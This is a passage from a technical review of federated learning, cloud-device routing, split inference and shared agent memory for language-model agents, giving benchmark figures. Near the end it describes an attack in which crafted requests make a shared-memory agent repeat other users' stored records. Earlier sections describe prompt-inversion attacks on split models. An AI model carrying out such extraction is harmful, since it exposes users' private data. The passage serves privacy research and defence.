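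The full method also slowed the server, raising the time per round on the smaller model from about two minutes to eight. That would use up most of the time saved on a 10-megabit link. A simpler variant took almost no extra time and scored 34.3 and 61.1.

### Sending predictions instead of weights

In federated distillation, clients send their models' predictions instead of the weights. Each client runs its model on the same unlabelled texts and sends the model's scores for each possible next token. The server averages the scores and trains a model to reproduce them.

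The size of this upload depends on the number of texts and the size of the vocabulary, not on the size of the model. Dubey and Huo used 2,048 texts and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each client uploads 412 MB per round at 32 bits per value. That is a little less than the 498 MB of GPT-2's weights. The same upload would be about a tenth of the full 4 GB for the billion-weight model in the opening example, but still larger than the 76 MB adapter.

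Distillation fails to transfer much of what the clients learn. It lowered perplexity from 59.2 to 43.6, while averaging the weights lowered it to 30.8. Compression explains little of this gap, since uncompressed predictions did about as badly. The server learns from only 2,048 next-token predictions per client in each round.

Raw scores can lie far outside the range that the grid covers, so compressing them with simple 8-bit rounding cut off more than half of them in the first round and raised perplexity to 145. Dubey and Huo first subtract the midpoint of each set of scores, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the differences between scores. They then add a small random offset, which the server knows and subtracts, so that the clients' rounding errors tend to cancel. With both steps, 4 bits did as well as 32 over ten repeated runs, but at 2 bits the model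 ended up worse than before training.

Distillation lets clients use different models, as long as they split text into the same tokens. Dubey and Huo trained one shared model from two GPT-2 clients and two GPT-Neo clients, whose weights cannot be averaged with GPT-2's. The shared model reached a perplexity of 47.2, compared with 45.4 when all four clients used GPT-2. When clients have identical models, averaging adapters works better than distillation.

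### Whether smaller updates are more private

A compressed update can still reveal private text. Sending fewer bits limits how much an update can contain, but private text takes up very little space. A 100-word message is about 600 bytes, and even the 0.3 MB adapter upload is about 500 times larger. Compression methods are also designed to keep the most informative part of the update. They limit how much data leaves the phone, but a privacy guarantee has to limit what anyone can work out from that data.

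*Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022) reports reconstructing data from both quantised and top-k gradients. Adapters make reconstruction harder because very different images can produce almost the same small update, according to *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026). Badiya, Manna and colleagues still recovered recognisable images from adapter updates after adding a few trainable parameters to the model's design. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) recovered both text and images from adapter gradients, using a malicious server that had altered the model.

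## Handing heavy computation to the cloud

A cloud model can help a device in three ways. In routing, a small model on the device handles what it can and software passes the rest to a large model in the cloud. In split computation, the device runs the first layers of a model and the cloud runs the others. In teaching, the cloud model produces training material for the device model, which then runs without the cloud.

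### Deciding which steps to send

A router is a function r(s, x). It takes the task x and the current state s, meaning what the agent sees now and has done so far, and returns 0 to keep the next step on the device or 1 to send it to the cloud. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), who built a router for agents called Hera, write its aim as

minimise E[Σ_t r(s_t, x)] subject to E[R_mixed] ≥ E[R_cloud]

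where R is the reward for completing the task. The router should call the cloud in as few steps as possible without failing more often than the cloud model would alone.

Most earlier routers decide once per request, which suits a single question, but an agent's steps vary in difficulty. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent had to cool a wine bottle and put it on the dining table. The device model and the cloud model both began by opening the first cabinet. By step 19, the device model had lost track of the bottle, which was already on the table, and chose to search another cabinet, while the cloud model picked the bottle up. At step 24 both chose to put it back, so only step 19 of these three needed the cloud.

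To see how common this is, they took tasks that only the cloud model completed and showed the device model the same states. The 7-billion-parameter device model chose the same action as the cloud model in 35% of steps on ALFWorld, the household simulation, and in 39% on the WebShop benchmark. They estimate that a perfect router would need the cloud for fewer than 25% of all steps.

They trained Hera, a small language model with a yes-or-no output, in two stages. The first stage uses the recordings just described and labels a step "cloud" wherever the two models disagree. These labels are crude, because two agents can search a kitchen in different orders and both find the bottle. The second stage therefore uses outcomes:

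1. The agent attempts each task eight times, with some randomness in the routing.
2. The training software finds states that several attempts passed through, and compares the average final reward after choosing the device there with the average after choosing the cloud.
3. If the averages differ by more than a margin ε, the better choice becomes the label. Otherwise the label is the choice that led to fewer cloud calls afterwards.

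On ALFWorld, the first stage alone achieved a success rate of 79.9% with 10.6 cloud calls per task, while both stages together achieved 86.1% with 5.3 calls. The margin ε controls the trade-off between success and cloud calls. With ε = 0, success rose to 92.6% and calls rose to 11.7 per task. With ε = 0.3, success fell to 65.7% and calls fell to 2.4.

The table gives the success rate, cloud fee and time per task at the standard margin of 0.05. In AppWorld, the third benchmark, agents write code that operates nine everyday apps. FrugalGPT is an older method that lets the device model answer first and calls the cloud if a scoring model rates the answer as unreliable.

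| | ALFWorld | WebShop | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device model alone | 48.6%, free, 123 s | 3.8%, free, 62 s | 0.6%, free, 144 s |
| Cloud model alone | 90.9%, 1.17¢, 174 s | 35.6%, 1.47¢, 182 s | 22.6%, 4.38¢, 333 s |
| Random, half of steps to the cloud | 79.1%, 0.89¢, 170 s | 27.6%, 0.83¢, 108 s | 5.4%, 2.25¢, 393 s |
| FrugalGPT | 83.7%, 0.87¢, 204 s | 31.8%, 1.21¢, 126 s | 18.5%, 3.75¢, 360 s |
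| Hera | 86.1%, 0.40¢, 106 s | 34.1%, 0.81¢, 112 s | 19.7%, 3.13¢, 286 s |

Averaged over the three benchmarks, Hera reached 92.5% of the cloud model's success rate and used the cloud in 46.3% of steps. This falls short of the stated aim, and the number of cloud calls is about twice the estimated minimum. Hera's lead is clearest on ALFWorld. On AppWorld, another trained router, RouteLLM, cost the same as Hera and finished 20 seconds sooner, but succeeded in 17.6% of tasks, about two percentage points fewer. Zhang and colleagues also ran the older routers at every step, so the comparison supports their training method but does not test whether deciding at each step works better than deciding once per task.

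The "device" in these tests was a desktop graphics card. Niu and colleagues list it at 450 watts, compared with 1.5 to 10 watts for phones and headsets. At the 16-bit precision used, the device model takes up about 14 GB, more than the memory of a 12 GB phone. The times in the table are therefore a poor guide to speeds on phones.

### A device model that asks for help

A separate router that decides which problems to send to the cloud has to judge difficulty from a problem's wording, but similarly worded mathematics questions can differ greatly in difficulty. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning*, instead trained the device model to call the cloud model itself, using the same reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems.

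The device model receives a reward α_a for answering correctly itself and a smaller reward α_c for sending the question to the cloud when the cloud answers correctly. If nothing else is rewarded, and the device model is right with probability p and the cloud with probability q, sending the question to the cloud has the higher expected reward when p < q·α_c/α_a. For example, if α_c is half of α_a and the cloud is right 94% of the time, the device model should send any question it has less than a 47% chance of answering correctly.

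Rewards alone can push a device model into always asking the cloud or never asking it. Fang and colleagues therefore choose the training questions in each round, keeping those the device model solved at least once in several attempts and adding a limited number that only the cloud solved. With the same rewards and a more standard training algorithm, the model ended up asking the cloud on about 60% of questions.

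They tested the method on five mathematics benchmarks, using DeepSeek-R1 as the cloud model and allowing it at most 30% of the questions. The table shows average accuracy for two device models.

| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Device model alone, after training | 43.7% | 37.3% |
| Random 30% to the cloud | 58.2% | 53.0% |
| Separate router | 60.8% | 54.1% |
| Device model asks for help | 66.7% | 61.7% |
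| Cloud model alone | 93.8% | 93.8% |

The separate router did only one to three points better than random choice. Accuracy would be 73.7% if the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model sent the cloud only questions it would have got wrong and the cloud solved all of them. Asking for help closed a little over half of the gap between random choice and that ceiling. Of the questions the model kept, it still got 44% wrong. The method also needs tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics problems, which rules out tasks such as judging the tone of an email.

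### When sending is faster

Let T_d be the time the device needs for a step and T_c the time the cloud needs, including the upload and the network delay. Let p be the share of steps that go to the cloud. If a router decides first and takes t_r, the average step takes t_r + (1−p)T_d + pT_c. This beats sending everything when

t_r < (1−p)(T_c − T_d)

Hera's router takes 0.06 seconds per step, so this condition is easy to meet on the desktop card. If the device model has to run first, as in FrugalGPT, every step includes T_d and the condition becomes T_d < (1−p)T_c.

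The second condition is hard to meet on a phone. At 24 tokens per second, the speed the hot iPhone settled at, a 100-token step takes about 4.2 seconds. If the cloud takes 6 seconds per step, the combined system is slower than the cloud alone when the phone sends it more than 30% of steps.

Mistakes also add steps, so a fair comparison uses the time for a whole task, which is the number of steps times the average time per step. On AppWorld, sending a random half of the steps to the cloud took 393 seconds per task, longer than sending all of them, even though the device model was faster per step. Zhang and colleagues found that less planning by the cloud model led to longer, more repetitive attempts.

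### Planning in the cloud, acting on the phone

Another way to divide the work is by role. In *EcoAgent* (Yi, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a cloud model, GPT-4o, receives the instruction and the first screen and writes a plan, with a description of what the screen should show after each step. A small model on the device carries out the taps, and another compares the new screen with the description. The device contacts the cloud again only when they don't match, and then sends short text summaries of the screens so far, about 50 to 150 tokens each instead of more than 1,400 for an image. In a nine-step task from Yi and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the agent was adding a contact when an unexpected permission request interrupted the plan. It called the cloud twice in total.

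They tested EcoAgent on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. "Cloud calls" and "cloud tokens" are averages per task.

| Agent | Where the models run | Success | Cloud calls | Cloud tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | cloud | 28.4% | 13.39 | 87,469 |
| EcoAgent, 4B tapping model | both | 27.6% | 1.53 | 3,240 |
| EcoAgent, 2B tapping model | both | 25.6% | 1.87 | 3,545 |
| 2B tapping model alone | device | 7.0% | 0 | 0 |
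| V-Droid, 8B | device | 59.5% | 0 | 0 |

EcoAgent nearly matched M3A, which uses GPT-4o both to act and to check the result, while using 96% fewer tokens. With the 2B tapping model, EcoAgent took 3.9 seconds per step, compared with 15.3 for M3A. The 2025 preprint reports the same call and token counts but explains that they cover only successful tasks, so they exclude those used on the roughly 70% of tasks that failed.

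V-Droid, a single model that runs on the device, succeeded more than twice as often as EcoAgent, made no cloud calls and took 3.0 seconds per step. Yi and colleagues suggest using it as EcoAgent's tapping model, but did not test the combination. *K²-Agent*, a later system built on open models, reached a 76.1% success rate. The evidence that splitting work between the cloud and the device helps therefore comes from tests with weak device models. In separate tests, adding the cloud planner to the 2B tapping model raised success from 7.0% to 15.5%, and adding the on-device checker raised it to 25.6%.

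Agents may also be able to ask other agents for help. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) describes a test in which each agent ran a model with 4 billion parameters and could act, message another agent or consult the cloud. Each choice used up one of 50 steps. One agent with unlimited cloud calls did worse than two agents that never called the cloud. With larger cloud budgets, three or four agents did worse than two.

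### What routing reveals

Halving the number of cloud calls does not halve the information exposed to the cloud, because each call in Hera includes the task, the current observation and a window of earlier steps. On ALFWorld the window covers up to 50 steps, the maximum length of a task, so one call late in a task can reveal nearly everything the device did by itself. AppWorld's prompts include the user's name, email address and phone number. Zhang and colleagues list the lack of any filtering as a limitation.

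The choice of what to send also reveals information. A good router keeps routine requests on the phone and sends the unusual ones to the cloud. If the owner's assistant books restaurants locally but needs help finding a clinic for a rare condition, the server's few records about her will include the clinic search. An operator that knows how the router works can also infer that each request it receives was too hard for the device model. Sending steps at random would hide this, but on ALFWorld random routing lowered success from 86.1% to 79.1%, even with more cloud calls.

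*PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has a cloud model plan a calculation without receiving the private values. If a user asks what remains of a $1,234 bank balance after $1,000 rent, the device sends the labels BALANCE and RENT in place of the numbers. The cloud model returns subtract(BALANCE, RENT), and the device puts the numbers back and does the subtraction. Replacing the real values with invented numbers would work less well, because the cloud model might do the arithmetic itself and return a wrong answer. A small model on the device proposes which words to hide, and ordinary code makes the substitutions, so the same value always gets the same label.

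On three agent benchmarks, this approach improved accuracy by 15 to 36% over earlier device-cloud designs and cut leakage by a factor of two to six. Yuan and colleagues define leakage as sensitive values appearing word for word. The text sent to the cloud still reveals that the user pays rent and is worried about her balance, and anything the small model fails to flag is sent unchanged.

### Splitting a model between device and cloud

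In split computation, the device sends the server the output of its own layers instead of the text. This output, called activations, is one list of numbers per token. The server finishes the computation and picks the next token. According to Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, this keeps the device's workload small and lets the company keep most of its model secret. In the protocol they describe, the server writes the reply, so it can read the reply whether or not the prompt stays private.

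Activations are much larger than text. In a model whose layers are 4,096 numbers wide, at 16 bits each, one token's activations take 8,192 bytes, compared with about 4 bytes for its text. Activations for a 2,000-token prompt total about 16 MB and take 13 seconds to upload at 10 megabits per second, while the text would take less than a hundredth of a second. Rounding the activations to 8 bits halves the upload time. After the upload, each new token requires a round trip between device and server. With a network delay of 50 milliseconds per round trip, the delay alone adds 25 seconds to a 500-token reply.

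Split learning applies the same division to training. For each batch of text:

1. The device runs its layers on the text x and sends the activations h = f_C(x).
2. The server runs its layers on h, and the system computes the loss L, the error in predicting the next tokens.
3. The server updates its own weights and sends back ∂L/∂h, the gradient with respect to the activations.
4. The device combines ∂L/∂h with the derivatives of its own layers to get the gradient for its weights, and updates them.

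If the server computes the loss, it needs the user's text to compare with the predictions, so some designs split the model at a second point and keep the final layers on the device too.

The returned gradient is the same size as the activations, so each training token adds about 16 KB of traffic. A federated learning client that downloads and uploads the 76 MB adapter from the previous section exchanges about as much data as split learning does for 9,300 tokens. Split learning suits devices that are too weak to train an adapter on the full model, but its traffic grows with the amount of text.

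### Recovering text from activations

In March 2025, *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) called it an open question whether an attacker could recover prompts from a split language model, because earlier methods worked badly on long prompts. By July, *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reported recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens.

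Fan and Wang's attack assumes an honest-but-curious server that knows the whole model, including the device's layers. The server starts with random input vectors, runs them through those layers and compares the result with the activations the device sent. It adjusts the vectors 2,000 times to reduce the difference, then replaces each one with the closest token in the model's vocabulary. Different prompts almost never produce identical activations, so a close match nearly always means the right prompt.

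The attack was tested on general questions, which averaged 36 tokens, and on patients' messages to doctors, which averaged 112. It recovered more than 98% of the prompts' tokens on average with six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, and 92 to 99% with four Falcon3 models.

Split learning leaks more, because the server also has the gradient it returned to the device. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) measured the difference on GPT-2, split after its sixth layer, using 256 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each. The attacker knew the published weights of the device's layers but not how training had changed them.

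| What the attacker has | Tokens recovered | Passages recovered in full |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 94.2% | 13.7% |
| Activations and gradients | 97.4% | 37.8% |
| Activations, gradients and the trained device layers | 98.3% | 58.6% |

A three-point gain in per-token accuracy nearly tripled the number of passages recovered in full, because all 32 tokens have to be right. In another test, a simpler attack that saw only activations recovered 63% of tokens from Wikipedia, 65% from source code and 100% from synthetic clinical notes. The notes were generated from templates, so the 100% figure is weak evidence about real medical records.

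The defences tried so far leave much of the text recoverable or damage the model's output:

- Random noise. Fan and Wang recovered prompts accurately despite the usual noise and despite the deletion of part of the activations. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* reports that noise based on differential privacy still let attackers recover text with a similar meaning, even when the noise clearly worsened the model's answers.
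- Compression. Politis and Pappas reduced each token's 768 numbers to between 64 and 256. An attacker who knew the compression method still recovered 19 to 69% of tokens, depending on the layer where they split the model.
- Mixing in decoys. Blending each activation with one from an earlier batch cut full recovery to at most 1.5% of passages. The attacker still recovered 83 to 91% of tokens and about half to two-thirds of names, and the model's perplexity rose by 27 to 32%.
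- Targeted noise. Fan and Wang compute noise in the directions that most confuse reconstruction and least affect the answer. They report much better protection than plain noise with a small loss of quality, though they tested it against their own attack.

Encryption schemes that let a server compute on data it cannot read are too slow for weak devices, according to Fan and Wang. Companies can also use sealed server hardware to run a large model on private prompts.

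### Teaching the device model

Cloud-to-device distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. The simplest version needs only text: the cloud model solves tasks, and the device model trains on the solutions. If the operator has access to the cloud model's probabilities, the device model can learn from those too, by minimising

−Σ_v P_cloud(v) log P_device(v)

over the possible next tokens v. Suppose the cloud model continues "a table by the" with "window" at 60%, "door" at 30% and "bar" at 10%. A written example would contain only one of these words, while the probabilities teach all three at once. As in federated distillation, both models have to split text into the same tokens.

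Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can preserve much of the larger model's ability on narrow tasks. *Collaborative Inference and Learning between Edge SLMs and Cloud LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites TinyBERT, which kept 96% of BERT's performance. Both models are old and small by current standards, and small models still fall behind on long reasoning.

Teaching the device model from recorded cloud solutions is a one-time expense, while routing steps to the cloud costs money on every task. At the ALFWorld price of 1.17 cents per task, a thousand recorded solutions cost about $12. Hera's cloud fees of 0.40 cents per task reach that amount after about 3,000 tasks across all users. Hera's router was trained on recordings like these, and an operator could also use them to train the device model, so that the router sends fewer steps to the cloud.

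The privacy risk depends on where the tasks come from. If the operator writes them or takes them from public text, no personal data leaves users' phones, but the lessons will not cover sites specific to a user, such as her dentist's. Niu and colleagues describe a two-way arrangement in which devices also send back results, updated weights and "fresh insensitive samples" for the cloud model to learn from. If a small model on the device classifies the samples, as in PAAC, any sensitive one it labels insensitive reaches the cloud in readable form.

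## Sharing memories, skills and tool knowledge between agents

Agents can learn from each other without training by exchanging text, such as the earlier note about a clinic's booking form. Averaging weights works only if all clients run the same kind of model and have access to its weights. Exchanging text has neither requirement. Yang and colleagues point out that clients can therefore share prompts, notes and skills even if each uses a different closed model.

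### Five kinds of shared material

Yang and colleagues distinguish five components in an agent, each of which can produce something to share. A skill is a written procedure, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. A skill patch is a set of changes to a skill library.

| Kind | What clients send | How the server merges it | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | adapter weights, or the text of prompts | averages the weights; a language model merges prompts | attackers can invert weights; prompts can quote private examples |
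| Memory | lessons and workflows drawn from past tasks | a language model groups similar items, removes duplicates and ranks the rest | lessons can quote private content |
| Tool knowledge | descriptions of tools, counts of calls and successes | merges the descriptions, adds up the counts | descriptions reveal internal systems; recorded calls can contain customer data |
| Reward | weights of an evaluator, or scores for proposed evaluators | averages the weights, adds up the scores | the outcomes of individual cases |
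| Structured knowledge | concepts, rules about the environment, skill patches | averages numerical representations, compares rules, merges patches with an agent | which people or companies a client knows, and how it does business |

Text is usually much smaller than model weights. Yang and colleagues put tool knowledge at about 0.08 to 20 MB and skill patches at 0.1 to 0.3 MB, compared with 76 MB for the adapter in *Fed-SE*. The skill figure is the total for all messages to and from three clients over eight or nine rounds on one family of tasks, so the average message was 2 to 6 KB.

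Counts are the easiest kind of tool knowledge to protect. If one phone booked successfully through a restaurant's form in 18 of 20 attempts and another in 1 of 5, the server needs only the totals, 19 of 25, to estimate a success rate of 76%. Secure aggregation can therefore hide each phone's counts. Descriptions are harder to protect because the server has to read them to merge them. The value of descriptions is also uncertain. In the system whose tool knowledge reached 20 MB per client and round, a simple search method did better than every routing method that used a language model. The system's developers concluded that their benchmark could not measure whether sharing helped.

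Yang and colleagues know of no system that shares evaluators of agents' task attempts. Existing systems train models of what users prefer, sometimes with a final adjustment for each client. In a method that uses fewer resources, the server would propose several scoring rules, such as "the confirmation page shows the requested time". Each client would check how closely each rule's scores match the real outcomes of its own tasks and return one number per rule. The server would add up the numbers and keep the rule with the highest total.

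Rules about how an environment responds need a record of where they hold, because the same button can do different things on different websites. FedWorld, a system for sharing such rules, collects evidence for and against each one, then labels it as shared, specific to a group of clients, private or unresolved.

### Sharing experience and keeping preferences private

A lesson learned from one user can reflect that user's habits. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a memory system that shares procedures between users but keeps each user's preferences separate. It works in four steps.

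1. Local consolidation. After a task, a language model compares the record of it with up to five similar lessons in the user's own memory. It adds a lesson, rewrites or deletes an old one, or changes nothing. Its instructions tell it to replace personal details with a pointer to the relevant preference, so "book 7 pm by the window" might become "check the user's preferred time and seat".
2. Shared pool. The system passes on only the accepted changes. A language model compares them with similar lessons in the shared pool and decides separately how to edit it.
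3. Joint retrieval. When an agent starts a new task, the system searches the user's own lessons and the shared pool together and selects up to five. In web navigation, lessons about the same website come first and lessons about other websites only fill the remaining places.
4. Private preferences. The agent receives up to ten of its user's preferences at the start and can search for more during the task. The system fixes the user's identity in every search, so the agent cannot look up anyone else's preferences.

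In the web navigation test, agents chose the next action on recorded pages from real websites. Hu and colleagues simulated 20 users and gave one user the training examples for a website and another the test tasks. They also ran 771 tasks for 56 users in delivery, in-store purchases and travel. The table shows the percentage of correct steps for web navigation and the average task success for the service tasks.

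| Model | Web, own memory | Web, ShareMem | Services, own memory | Services, ShareMem | Services, other users' preferences added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 43.1 | 47.2 | 26.9 | 29.1 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 44.2 | 48.0 | 22.6 | 25.0 | 24.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 40.7 | 43.1 | 18.3 | 19.7 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.3 | 47.6 | 21.9 | 23.1 | 23.0 |

ShareMem raised the share of correct web steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points over the user's own memory. On the service tasks, adding other users' preferences lowered average success below ShareMem's for all four models, by 0.2 to 3.2 points. This happened although the system labelled each preference with its owner, reserved at least seven of the ten places for the current user and told the agent not to copy other people's values. Hu and colleagues' audit of the failures, done with a language model, confirmed that the agent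 had applied someone else's preference in 3.5% of 6,809 failed service tasks and in 10.7% of the coding tasks that Gemma failed.

Sharing helped only where users lacked experience of their own. When Hu and colleagues redistributed the training examples so that users already had lessons about the right website for half of the test tasks, Qwen's gain from sharing fell from 4.1 to 1.3 points. When users had lessons for 99% of the tasks, the gain disappeared. Sharing would therefore help the owner's assistant most with the dentist's form it fills in twice a year, and little with the taxi app it uses every week.

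The gain also depended on the quality of the lessons, which came from human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced them all with agents' own attempts, including the mistakes, ShareMem's advantage for Qwen fell from 4.7 points to 0.3. In another test, agents started with no lessons and kept only attempts that met a minimum accuracy, set at different levels from 50% to 99.9%. The advantage then ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 points. This filter required the correct steps, which a deployed assistant usually doesn't know.

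On a coding benchmark, updating the shared pool took 776,000 tokens when lessons were first consolidated locally, compared with 4.4 million when the language model read every raw session. Local consolidation also scored higher, at 69.3 out of 100 compared with 65.6.

### Merging skills for different agents

*FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shares longer procedures. Each client's model studies its own attempts and writes a patch that adds, edits or deletes files in its skill library. The client uploads the patch with a one-sentence summary and the task's score. An agent on the server keeps a table of which kinds of task each client can do and notes on why each client fails. It then edits each client's library separately, and can copy another client's skill, rewrite it to suit the client's model or leave it out.

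One task asked for a production plan and gave a single starting figure, 598.24, that combined overdue work and new demand. An agent that had learned only from its own attempts entered the whole figure as overdue work and so counted the demand twice. An agent with the shared library subtracted the first period's demand from the figure and got the plan right. A client with a different model had written the subtraction formula for one specific week and later generalised it.

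Three clients each attempted 166 tasks in 20 families, such as auditing a warehouse or extracting data from scanned documents. When every client used the same model, FederatedSkill raised the success rate from 37.4% for agents that learned alone to 45.8%. The average gain was 5.8 points when the clients used different models, and 4.8 points when they also used different agent software. A 6-point gain means that a client solves ten more tasks. The 44.4% gain in the paper's abstract comes from one model on one family of nine tasks, where it solved eight instead of four.

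Shared skills also caused failures. One client received another client's table of field names for four kinds of data, including retail and school records. Its next task concerned data-centre hardware, which the table did not cover, so the agent used generic names and failed. A client without the table read the right names from the instructions and succeeded. Tailoring the libraries to each client seems to help. On five task families, tailored libraries scored 9.8 to 12.2 points higher than giving every client the same skill.

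In *Federation over Text*, Yao, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) compared FederatedSkill with their own system, in which agents upload summaries of the methods they used and the server merges these into a single library of about 25 general lessons. They built each library from 23 everyday computer tasks, then tested it on those tasks and on new ones from the same benchmark, using DeepSeek V4 Flash.

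| | Tasks used to build the library | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working alone | 84.1% | 84.7% |
| FederatedSkill | 88.4% | 76.1% |
| Summaries pooled without merging | 87.0% | 76.9% |
| Merged library | 94.2% | 92.2% |

On new tasks, two of the three ways of sharing did worse than not sharing. Yao and colleagues developed the best-performing system, so its comparison with FederatedSkill needs an independent test. The gap between pooled and merged summaries is more convincing because the same agents wrote both. Merging can correct the mistakes that pooling passes on from each agent. Across Yao and colleagues' everyday and cross-domain tests, the merged library raised performance by 11.9 points on average.

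### Testing a lesson before adopting it

A client can protect itself by testing each lesson on its own tasks. Yang and colleagues describe a gate that starts with the agent the client would have without sharing. The gate adds candidate lessons one at a time, and keeps a lesson only if the agent's measured success rate rises by at least 2e, where

e = √( ((m + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/η)) / (2n) )

Here m is the number of candidate lessons, n is the number of held-out tasks and η is the accepted probability of ending up worse off.

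A success rate measured on n tasks differs from the true rate by chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error larger than e to 2·exp(−2ne²). The gate compares two measured rates, each of which could be off by e, so it requires a measured improvement of 2e. Depending on which lessons it accepts, the gate could test any of 2^m different agents, and the formula makes e large enough to cover all of them at once. If every measurement is within e of the true rate, no accepted lesson lowers the agent's true success rate.

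With ten candidate lessons, 95% confidence and 1,000 held-out tasks, the numerator is 11 × 0.693 + 2.996 = 10.62. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives e = 0.073, so a lesson must raise measured success by 14.6 percentage points. The table shows other cases at the same confidence.

| Candidate lessons | Held-out tasks | Measured gain required |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 166 | 35.8 points |
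| 10 | 1,000 | 14.6 points |
| 10 | about 13,000 | 4 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 9.4 points |
| 1 | about 5,500 | 4 points |

Most of the gains above are too small to pass the test. ShareMem's pool added 2.35 to 4.10 points in web navigation, and FederatedSkill's libraries added about 5 to 8. If ten lessons each contributed 0.4 points, testing them one by one would take about 1.3 million tasks. The tasks must also resemble the client's own, and an owner who gave her assistant ten tasks a day would need more than three and a half years to collect even 13,000 tasks.

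Yang and colleagues suggest filtering the lessons first or testing them in batches. A filter can drop lessons the client already has, lessons from very different work and lessons that need tools it lacks. Testing ten lessons as one batch lowers the threshold to that for a single lesson, but a harmful lesson can then pass if grouped with nine good ones.

A less cautious test would need far fewer tasks, because the gate allows for the worst possible spread of results and treats the two success rates as separate measurements. Suppose the client instead runs both agents on the same 1,000 tasks, and a lesson fixes 6% of them and breaks 2%. The net gain is 4 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.9, so it would be easy to detect. This estimate covers one lesson and lacks the gate's guarantee, but it is closer to what a company with a few thousand test cases could do.

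### What a shared lesson reveals

A lesson shared as text can quote a private record directly, so an attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the record from gradients. The usual protections for model updates also work poorly on text. Secure aggregation does not work if a language model has to read the individual lessons to merge them. Differential privacy usually adds noise to numbers, and noise is harder to add to a sentence. Any private details left in the merged text may then reach every client. However, the owner can read a lesson before it leaves her phone, whereas reading the millions of numbers in an adapter would tell her little.

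Yang, Yao and colleagues audited what FederatedSkill uploads. They used a language model to find 1,123 sensitive details in the records of agents' attempts, then checked how many of them other texts revealed.

| Text | Sensitive details revealed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary summary of the attempt | 52.0% |
| Public description of the task | 22.5% |
| Uploaded skill patch | 5.1% |
| Merged patch sent back to clients | 0.1% |
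| Patch from an unrelated task | 0.1% |

The instruction to leave out task-specific values therefore made a large difference, although 57 details still reached the server. The public descriptions revealed more than the patches did, so some of the "sensitive" details were not secret. Yang, Yao and colleagues also planted six invented personal details, including names and an identity number, in nine records. None appeared in the resulting patches, but zero leaks in 54 checks is compatible with a true leak rate of about 5%, and all nine records came from one family of tasks.

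The patches also leaked some information about the tasks. When an attacker's model tried to reconstruct each task from its patch, the reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.53 to the real description. The average was 0.36 with patches from unrelated tasks and 0.80 with ordinary summaries, so the matching patches scored about 40% of the way from the first figure to the second.

Yao and colleagues ran a similar attack on uploads from their 23 everyday tasks. The attacker recovered 26 items of personal information from raw transcripts, 11 from FederatedSkill's uploads and none from the uploads of Yao and colleagues' system. FederatedSkill may have done worse here than in its developers' audit because that audit used tasks without any real personal information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their summaries can still reveal the subject of a task, for example through a file name.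 A better attacker might have found more in either audit.

### Getting memories out of an agent

Stored memories can also leak to people who never receive an upload. An agent that serves many users from one memory may retrieve past records similar to each request and add them to its prompt as examples. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes an attack in which an outsider who can only send requests to such an agent writes one that makes it repeat those records in its output, including other users' questions. The attacker then varies the wording to retrieve different records each time.

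Access rules do not reliably prevent this kind of exposure. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports tests in which a search by meaning returned entries outside the permitted scope in 43.9% of 164 forbidden searches and missed the right entry in 14.3% of 28 permitted ones. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) reports that even fully separate memories can leak through a malicious tool, because agents include remembered details in the requests they send to tools.

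Checking only an agent's final answer misses many leaks of private data. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five language models in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. Final answers leaked private data in 43.2% of cases with a single agent and 27.2% with several agents working together. The figure for several agents rose to 68.9% when messages between agents and their shared memory were also counted.

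In *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for assistants shared by groups such as hospital staff and households, no method combined useful answers, strong access control and reliable deletion. Putting the whole history in the prompt often gave the best access control and deletion but used many tokens. Methods that search a separate store used fewer tokens but still leaked unauthorised or deleted information.

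### Limiting what enters shared memory

Some systems try to stop private details from entering shared memory. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, built MIXUA, which assigns each entry to one of four audiences: one user with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, or everyone. The system splits the record of each task into a reusable part and a protected part, and a separate writer turns each part into memory entries. Entries from the protected part can go only into the owner's memory, even if the writer classifies them as harmless.

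In tests with five users and seven combinations of model and agent software, MIXUA solved up to 89.8% of tasks in the final round, compared with 85.5% for one memory shared by everyone and 72.0% for no memory. Many of these tasks had come up in earlier rounds, so a stored solution could help directly. On tasks that no user had attempted before, MIXUA scored 10.1 points higher than no memory, and the single shared memory scored 5.5 points higher.

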